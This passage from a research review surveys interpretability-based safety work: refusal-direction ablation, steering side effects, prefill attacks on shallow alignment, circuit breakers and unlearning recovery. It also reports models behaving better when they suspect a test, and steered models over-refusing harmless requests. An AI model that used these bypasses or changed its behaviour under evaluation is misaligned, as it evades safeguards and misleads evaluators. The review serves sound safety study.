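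They then tested that direction on new prompts. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When they removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer and often wrote unsafe completions. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, a Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

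So the direction was close to both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it did little damage to the models' other abilities. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%. But scores on TruthfulQA fell in every model family, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest models. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which may overlap with what models refuse.

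Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the direction permanently, cheaply and without any examples of harmful text. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

The refusal direction also explains less than it appears to. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They chose it partly by its effect on outputs, so its success on new prompts confirms that effect without establishing that the direction represents refusal.

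According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, but steering with any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. An analysis with SAEs suggests that this is because the kinds share a core set of features, and the other features mostly affect the style of the refusal.

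If all these directions only change how readily the model refuses, a developer can't use them to get a safe and useful answer to a dual-use question. Separating harmfulness from refusal looks more promising, because a developer could then make the model more careful about danger without directly making it refuse.

### Steering only when a condition holds

An obvious remedy for refusals about yoga is to add the refusal direction only when the request is harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, did this with two vectors. The *behaviour vector* v produces refusal. The *condition vector* c detects the kind of prompt that should trigger it. The score is the cosine similarity between the activation and its own projection onto c:

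s(h) = sim(h, proj_c h)

This equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c. If the score passes the threshold, the program adds αv at the chosen layers for the rest of the completion.

To find the vector c, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset. They then searched for the best layer and threshold, and for whether the model should refuse when the score was above or below that threshold. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to refuse when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048. So c was a vector that happened to separate the two sets of prompts, rather than a measure of harm that rises as prompts get worse.

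They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Refusal rates for three of them were:

| Model | Harmful prompts, before → after | Harmless prompts, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering therefore brought weakly trained models to about the same refusal rates without further training.

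The test was fairly easy. The harmless prompts were everyday requests, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and few would look harmful to anyone. They came from the same source as the harmless prompts used to find c. The pyrogen request in engineering wording is the hard case, and these results don't show how the condition would handle it. Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. In the euro example, the conditionally steered model answered, but the first "country" it listed was the European Union.

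The method's most practical advantage is that developers can combine conditions into rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Reversing the comparison gives "refuse everything except health questions", and this worked even for categories the researchers hadn't used to build the vector. It worked better when the permitted category was unlike the others, such as hate speech, than when it was similar to them, such as legal opinions. Adding refusals for some categories while removing them for others was also less reliable, because the rules can conflict.

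### Capping along the assistant axis

Behaviours other than refusal are also worth steering. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it stops behaving like the helpful assistant its developers trained. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded each model's average activation for each character. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average across the characters.

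The models' position on this axis changed with the conversation. Coding and writing help kept them close to the assistant end. They moved away from it when a simulated user was in emotional difficulty or pressed them about their own awareness. Distance from the assistant end in one turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the next, at 0.39 to 0.52. But distance didn't measure harm itself, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant and "demon" gave more harmful answers.

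Adding the axis to the activations made the models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that use role-play to get past safety training. The steered models refused only slightly more often, and usually gave a harmless answer to the question. When asked to play a role and say how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, the unsteered Llama model suggested vandalism and cyber attacks, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators. Such answers are much closer than refusals to the completions that Yuan and colleagues trained for.

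Constant addition also changes conversations where nothing is wrong, so Lu and colleagues used a cap. Because they wanted to stop the value falling too low, their version sets a minimum:

h ← h − min(v · h − τ, 0)v

If τ is 2, the formula adds 1.5v when the projection is 0.5 and changes nothing when it is 3. The researchers set τ to the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded values, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. Capping one layer wasn't enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each model.

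The best settings cut harmful responses to the role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose those settings using the same kinds of test, so the figure may be somewhat too high. They also replayed several long conversations. In one, the uncapped Llama model eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The capped model treated the same messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

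None of the three models was a frontier model, and the researchers ran them without step-by-step reasoning. Still, this is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help. The researchers explained the models' misbehavior as drift out of character. That explanation predicted which conversations would go wrong, and a fix based on it worked on quite different kinds of prompts and conversations.

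### Turning up a refusal feature

The directions so far came from comparing groups of texts. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) instead used an SAE feature, which should be more precise if each feature represents one concept. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training.

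To find a refusal feature, researchers had the model refuse one request for weapon instructions and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then amplified each one separately on 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

They steered by *clamping*, which means fixing the feature's activity at a constant c whatever the text. Because they passed on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, clamping amounts to

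h ← h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's natural activity and dᵢ its direction. On a maths problem fᵢ is probably near zero, so the model gets almost the full push of c at every token, even though there is nothing to refuse.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals of unsafe prompts, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusals of unsafe prompts, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
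| Refusals of safe prompts, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refusals of safe prompts, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Truthfulness, TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

WildGuard and XSTest are sets of safe and unsafe prompts, and many of WildGuard's are adversarial. Steering also made the model more resistant to attacks over several turns. But at the stronger setting, steering made the model refuse about two-thirds of WildGuard's safe prompts and lowered its MMLU score to not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

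The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer them. The researchers found no refusals among its benchmark answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Running the model through the SAE without steering barely changed the scores, so the SAE itself did not cause the drop. To test whether the drop was specific to refusal, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. This harmed performance at least as much, and the model credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also increased refusals and lowered scores.

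The choice of feature explains some of the loss. In the initial search, the unsteered model refused unsafe prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. Clamping feature 22373 to 12 reduced that gap to 32 points, making refusals less selective, while clamping feature 20528 widened it to about 67. On the full tests, clamping 20528 to 12 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 79.1% and of safe ones to only 19.5%, and left the mathematics score at 76.9%. O'Brien and colleagues picked 22373, which produced the most refusals. For a developer who cares about benign completions, 20528 would probably have been the better choice, although clamping it still lowered the MMLU score by 11 points.

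They also tried a conditional version that steered the model only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 27.6 points, compared with 37.7 for constant steering, and most of the damage disappeared. The increase was smaller because the classifier missed some unsafe prompts. The design is sensible, but it depends heavily on a classifier that reads only the prompt.

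### Loss of robustness

Benchmark scores can miss more worrying side effects of steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé of the University of Maryland studied steering meant to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They asked whether a steered model keeps its general abilities, still refuses plainly harmful requests, and still refuses when someone is trying to get around its refusals.

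They applied five steering methods to four models. They set up each method to preserve proper refusals, usually by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples used to find the steering direction. The ranges below cover the five methods.

| Model | Answers harmless look-alikes | Safe on plainly harmful requests | Safe under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 88–94% | 97% → 87–98% | 55% → 25–36% |
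| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 88–94% | 88% → 85–93% | 60% → 42–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 84–100% | 95% → 87–96% | 92% → 77–84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72–81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44–50% |

The models also kept their general abilities, except that one method badly damaged the Qwen model's. Every method made every model less safe under attack, but a developer who ran only the usual checks would have concluded that the steering was safe.

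Goyal and Daumé suggest that steering makes models less robust because it pushes whatever lies near harmless requests toward compliance, including harmful requests in disguise. When they plotted the activations, the disguised requests lay much nearer to harmless requests than undisguised harmful requests did. The method that did best overall first subtracts from the over-refusal direction any part it shares with proper refusal. That reduced the loss of robustness in most of the models but didn't prevent it.

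Even steering that is unrelated to refusal can weaken it. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward writing valid JSON, a format for structured data. The models wrote more valid JSON, but they also answered more of 400 directly harmful requests: the rate rose from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B, from 2.0% to 20.0% in Llama 3 8B, and from 3.2% to 15.5% in Gemma 7B. Steering toward compliance with harmless requests weakened refusal more. Llama 3 8B stopped refusing harmless requests, 2% of which it had refused before, but its rate of harmful answers rose to 38.5%. Attacks also succeeded more often against the steered models.

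Xiong and colleagues think the explanation lies in the first few tokens. A refusal tends to begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and steering toward a different opening makes that phrase less likely. A model that has begun an answer tends to finish it.

### Random directions

If steering toward JSON can weaken refusal, perhaps any steering of the same strength can. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this with random directions. Without steering, the models complied with none of 100 harmful requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. Across 1,000 random directions and all the requests, compliance averaged 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

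The added vector was large, at half to three-quarters the length of a typical activation, but the models did not visibly break down. At the strength used for Llama, the MMLU score fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers also counted incoherent answers as safe, so the compliance figures don't include gibberish.

Steering with SAE features was no safer than steering with random directions. Of 1,000 features tested in Llama, 817 led the model to comply with at least one harmful request. The most effective had innocent descriptions, such as modal verbs, brand identity or giving a list of options. They had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, so a developer couldn't screen them out by checking for it. A feature that weakened refusal of one request didn't reliably weaken refusal of others, which makes it difficult to test features in advance.

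Korznikov and colleagues conclude that precise control of a model's internals doesn't guarantee precise control of its behaviour. Their result also implies that a steering study reporting a small effect shows very little unless it tests a random direction for comparison. For example, if subtracting a direction labelled "caution" raises harmful compliance from 0% to 4%, subtracting a random direction of the same length might raise it as much. The effects that Arditi and colleagues found are far too large to explain in this way, but many smaller ones may not be.

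### Removing a model's suspicion that it is in a test

These controls matter most when researchers use steering to check a model's behaviour rather than improve it. Models increasingly recognise safety tests and may behave well because of that, and asking a model can't conclusively show whether it did so.

Steering offers a more direct way to check whether a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that is stronger when a prompt looks like a test than when it looks like real use. They run the safety test as normal, then again with that direction suppressed, and compare how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic has used this method in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Suppressing that model's internal signs of suspicion increased misbehaviour in some of the tests, so at least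 part of its good behaviour there may have depended on suspecting a test.

Steering may also have produced such a result simply by disturbing the model, as random directions do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally, in 6% with suspicion suppressed, and in 5% when steered with random directions of the same size. Only one of the four extra percentage points would then be due to suppressing suspicion.

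A random control can't rule out that the direction represents something broader, such as "this situation is fake or suspicious". An assistant that handles email needs that suspicion to recognise a fraudulent invoice. Suppressing it could make the model more gullible, and the steered model might then do harm that it would avoid in real use, when its suspicion is intact. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the steered model also gets worse at spotting ordinary scams.

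A reassuring result is also hard to interpret. If behaviour stays the same when researchers suppress the direction, the model may behave well whether or not it represents the situation as a possible test. Or it may still represent the situation that way, in a form the direction doesn't capture.

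## What safety training changes inside a model, and training objectives built on that finding

A steering program changes a model's activations only while it runs, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. Training instead changes the model's parameters. Developers already train models for safety, and knowing what that training changes inside a model can help them design a better objective. Two studies from 2024 suggest that the usual safety training changes less inside a model than the model's behaviour implies.

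### Toxic neurons that training leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, to write less toxic text and compared the result with the original model.

They first looked for toxic components in the original model. They trained a linear probe on about 560,000 labelled online comments, and it distinguished toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. They then searched for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these neurons mostly promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a single neuron's vector at the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, so these vectors influenced what the model wrote.

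For training, the researchers generated 24,576 pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic, and used DPO. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability of the preferred continuation under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation. At the start, P = N = 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred text and halving that of the toxic text lowers the loss to 0.22. The loss depends only on the probabilities of text, so a model can lower it equally well by losing its toxic neurons or by no longer activating them.

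Safety training lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons' weights or any others. The toxic neurons became less active on the prompts that used to trigger them because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an *offset*, a consistent shift that moved activations away from the region where those neurons respond.

As a toy example, suppose a neuron's activity is k · h, where k = (1, 0) holds its input weights and h is its input. If a prompt gives h = (3, 1), the activity is 3. An offset of (−2.7, 0) from earlier layers changes h to (0.3, 1) and lowers the activity to 0.3, although the neuron's weights are unchanged. Multiplying k by ten brings the activity back to 3.

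Lee and colleagues amplified seven toxic neurons in the trained model, and its toxicity score rose back to 0.458. This is stronger evidence that the neurons still worked than that training only taught the model to avoid them, because amplifying toxic neurons might make any model more toxic. The drop in the neurons' activity is better evidence of avoidance. The researchers suspect that training has this effect because it penalises drifting from the starting model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

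GPT-2 medium was a small model even in 2024, and it was not a chat model. Toxicity is also an unusually easy target because much of it depends on particular words, while dangerous advice often uses ordinary ones.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests with their pretrained versions. They gave both versions of a model 330 harmful instructions, each followed by the first part of a harmful answer, and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token. A large divergence at a position means that safety training changed what the model would write there.

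The divergence between the chat and pretrained models was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, for both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

p(answer | x) = p(first token | x) × p(rest | x, first token)

If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But if anything gets the model past the first token, the answer's probability rises to 0.9.

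Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so graders have little chance to penalise what follows one.

Qi and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they made pretrained Llama and Gemma models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so a stock phrase can produce most of the apparent safety. Second, they gave the Llama chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it produced harmful text 42.1% of the time. The explanation also fits the finding that steering a model toward JSON,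 which changes how its answers begin, weakens refusal.

These measurements require only the models' output probabilities, not access to their activations. They still explain a fault, and that explanation implied two repairs that the researchers could test.

### Two repairs

Qi and colleagues' first repair was to train on answers that start badly and recover. Each example contains a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The text is incoherent, which is why ordinary training data lacks anything like it. The loss is

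α · average of −log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) + (1 − α) · average of −log p(y′ | x′)

The first term teaches the model to refuse even after k harmful tokens. The researchers set k to 0 half the time and otherwise chose it at random between 1 and 100. The second term trains the model on ordinary instructions x′ paired with the original model's answers y′, to preserve the rest of its behaviour. The researchers used 256 harmful examples and set α to 0.2.

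| Harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training examples, so the last two are better evidence for the diagnosis. Training did not include the attacks in those last two tests, but extending safety deeper into the answer still helped against them. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

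The second repair addresses that problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the original chat model on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. They therefore limited how far those tokens' probabilities could move. Their objective multiplies the ordinary gradient at token t by a weight:

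wₜ = 2σ(βₜ · [log p₀(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)])

Here p₀ is the safety-trained model and p is the one in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under p₀. The constant βₜ, which sets how quickly the weight shrinks, is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. If training has made a token 7.4 times as likely, the difference in brackets is −2. The weight is then about 0.04 at the third token, where learning has nearly stopped, and 0.90 at the thirtieth.

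| Fine-tuning data for Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, constrained loss | Score on the task, ordinary → constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |

The constraint has little downside except in mathematics, where the ordinary loss did little harm anyway. It suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, since someone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

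*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on the same diagnosis. It introduces preference training in stages and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression over tokens 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models were also more robust when someone supplied the start of a harmful answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the activations there. A linear probe could separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the longer the response had run. The response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. So a model can continue writing a harmful answer even when its activations clearly indicate the harm, which output probabilities can't show. A developer could try a training objective that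 acts directly on the activations.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed an objective of this kind in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that attackers can keep finding new prompts that lead to a harmful answer, but the model has to pass through some harmful internal state to write that answer. If training disrupts that state, it shouldn't matter which prompt led to it.

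The training keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. For harmful text, let h₀ be the original's activation and h the new model's. The *rerouting loss* is

max(0, cos(h, h₀))

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If h₀ = (3, 4), an activation of (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96, and (−4, 3) gives zero. Turning further, to (−3, −4), does not lower the loss any more, because the maximum stops it at zero. For harmless text, the *retain loss* is the distance ‖h − h₀‖, which penalises any change.

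The rerouting term has all the weight at the start of training, and the two terms have equal weight by the end.

A model that already refuses harmful requests won't enter the harmful state when it reads one, so the researchers deleted the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. For Llama 3, they also put refusals in the harmless set to keep the training from damaging the model's ability to refuse.

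These were the main results in 2024. The averages cover ten conditions, nine of which are attacks. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Model | Harmful answers, no attack | Start of a harmful answer supplied | Average | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against one attack | 16.5% | 46.9% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 7.53 |
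| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 84.9% | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 8.00 |

The second row shows a model whose developers trained it on examples of one particular attack. It did better than circuit breakers against that attack (7.8% harmful answers compared with 11.2%) but much worse against most of the others. Zou and colleagues didn't train on any of the attacks, although they used some example attacks to choose their settings.

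The benefit also depended on how well the harmful examples covered the harm in question. When the researchers trained on one category at a time, the benefit carried over to other harms better from broad categories, such as illegal activities, than from narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. The second increase is large for a model that serves the public. The rerouting loss also pushes a model out of one state without specifying another, so the model may produce gibberish. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting this with a probe and replacing the text with a message that explains the problem. That would be benign, but it falls well short of the safe and useful answers OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give.

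Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler use of the same idea that left the model unchanged. They trained small probes to recognise harmful activations and stopped the completion whenever a probe detected them. At about the same rate of over-refusal, the better probe reduced harmful answers over five conditions from 80.6% to 14.3% for Mistral, while circuit breakers reduced them to 11.2%. For Llama, the probe reduced them from 32.6% to 6.8%, and circuit breakers to 3.1%. The comparison favours the probe because the attackers didn't know about it and so didn't try to fool it. Still, most of the gain seems to come from checking for a harmful state throughout the answer, which developers can do without retraining the model.

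Later tests bypassed several defences of this kind, and Schwinn (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original robustness figures may be too high.

### Latent adversarial training

Training against examples of attacks tends to protect a model from those attacks and not much else. *Latent adversarial training* tries to avoid this by attacking the activations instead of the prompt ("latent" refers to the model's internal state). Its objective has two nested steps:

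minimise over the model's parameters: the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p(r | x, h + δ)

Here x is a harmful request, r is the response the developer wants, h is an activation and δ is a small change to it. The inner step searches for the δ that makes r least likely, and the outer step updates the model to give r despite that change. As in the other objectives, a second term trains the model on harmless requests to keep it useful.

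Many prompts might weaken refusal through the same internal change, such as a shift against the refusal direction. If so, training against that change could protect the model from all of them, including prompts nobody has thought of. When Zou and colleagues altered activations to weaken refusal, the ordinary Llama 3 model gave harmful answers 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the model with circuit breakers.

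The limit ε is hard to choose. If it is too small, the model learns to resist changes that wouldn't have mattered. If it is too large, the search finds activations that no real prompt could produce, and learning to handle them may make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

One advantage of latent adversarial training over circuit breakers for producing benign completions is that the developer chooses the target response r, which could be a safe partial answer to a dual-use question instead of a refusal. But the method requires very little explanation of the model's internals, because the inner search finds weak points automatically and nobody has to know what they represent.

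### Misdirecting hazardous knowledge

*Unlearning* is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model after training. If a model contains no knowledge of how to make a weapon, for example, no prompt can get it to explain how.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure progress. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive material. The paper also proposes an unlearning method, first called contrastive unlearn tuning.

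That method starts with a direction that is supposed to represent ignorance. For a keyword such as "penetration testing", the researchers recorded the model's activations on "You are a novice at penetration testing" and on the same sentence with "an expert", and subtracted the second from the first to get u. On text about the hazardous subject, the *forget loss* is

‖h − (h₀ + c · u)‖²

where h₀ is the original model's activation and c is a constant. This pushes the new activation h toward what a novice's would supposedly be. On unrelated Wikipedia text, a retain loss ‖h − h₀‖² holds the activations in place. The total is the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss. The researchers computed it at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it.

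The method soon became *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), with a simpler forget loss:

‖h − α · u‖²

In this version u is a fixed random direction and α is a large number. This bears on whether explanations help, because the original direction was justified by an explanation about novices and experts, and RMU works without it. Apparently it is enough to push activations far from where they were. Circuit breakers support this, since their objective doesn't specify where activations should end up.

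The first version had a large effect on two open models in 2024. Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

General biology and computer science survived well. Introductory virology and computer security did not, so a student or a defender would lose legitimate help.

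Li and colleagues tested whether the model still had the knowledge and merely failed to express it. They trained linear probes on every layer to pick the right answer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack on one question from each of the two subjects. The attack got the answer from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. They concluded that the method does more than hide information superficially.

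The probe result is weaker evidence that the model lost the hazardous knowledge than it looks. A probe uses activations, and the training is designed to scramble them whenever the text concerns the hazardous subject. The facts could remain in the parameters even if the probe can't recover them from the activations.

### Hidden or removed

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the models these facts, so the models must have kept them. Deeb and Roger report that none of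 the unlearning techniques they tested removed a significant fraction of the information.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the neuron methods they had tried for detection and steering to study how hazardous knowledge is hidden inside unlearned models. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge. A 2026 news report from 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, describes the tests.

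In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. They tested 23 unlearned models on the benchmark's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Fourteen still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. A model might recognise some correct answers from their wording alone, so the ideal comparison would be a model that never saw the facts. Even so, a multiple-choice score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

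They found two main ways in which training had hidden it:

- Some methods had created something like a trigger. When the text concerned cybersecurity, it disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual exam were of this type.
- Others blocked the answer near the output. The correct answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and later layers suppressed it. Neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, or more.

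Interventions support this account. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that direction alone raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models with about 460,000 neurons, restoring a few dozen to their original behaviour recovered some of the suppressed answers. This could in principle put knowledge back, since it restores a little of the original model, but a few dozen neurons seem far too few to hold it all.

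This closely parallels the finding on GPT-2's toxic neurons. In both cases, the objective rewarded a change in the model's output, training achieved it with a small internal change, and the underlying ability remained. RMU's objective acts on activations, but it still doesn't require removing the knowledge from the parameters.

Other studies from late 2026 reach similar results by changing the questions. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes two versions of the open model Qwen3 8B that refused all 159 test questions about geography. When the models judged candidate answers one at a time, with the right answer among them, they picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. Models unlearned with RMU showed the same gap between question formats. In Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), standard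 tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but different questions and strategic prompts could still recover some of it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests.

Some developers of unlearning methods say much the same about their own work. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4% in one model, but accuracy on the cybersecurity questions only fell from 49.32% to 48.01%. The researchers conclude that the method mainly teaches the model to refuse.

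*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) does not put RMU in this group. It counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt can recover it without further training, and as erased if no prompt can. By that test, it classes circuit breaking as concealment and RMU as erasure, though it accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. This classification is hard to reconcile with the results on question formats. The two studies may have used different settings, and in practice "no prompt can recover it" means that none of the prompts the researchers tried did.

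Researchers still compare new methods against RMU. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested it on biology questions with Gemma 4, a recent open model. RMU initially removed more knowledge than the study's own method, which moves hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that developers can delete. Both methods damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects about equally. Newer objectives may be more precise. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested methods for making models forget people's occupations. RMU and the study's own method, PINT, both brought accuracy on occupations close to chance, but only PINT preserved the models' knowledge of the same people's university majors. Probes recovered some of the forgotten material after PINT, but less than after any other method tested.

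Hiding knowledge is arguably often enough. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) grants that many developers only need a model not to disclose something, and that controlling its outputs can meet that need. It objects to calling this unlearning, because the knowledge may come back under a new kind of question or after more training. The importance of this risk depends on who holds the model. Li and colleagues had in mind companies that keep the weights private, and proposed giving the public access to the unlearned model and approved researchers access to the original. In that setting, a hidden fact is a risk only if some prompt brings it out. If the company releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, and Deeb and Roger's result suggests that much of the knowledge would return.

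## Predicting from the training data what a model will learn

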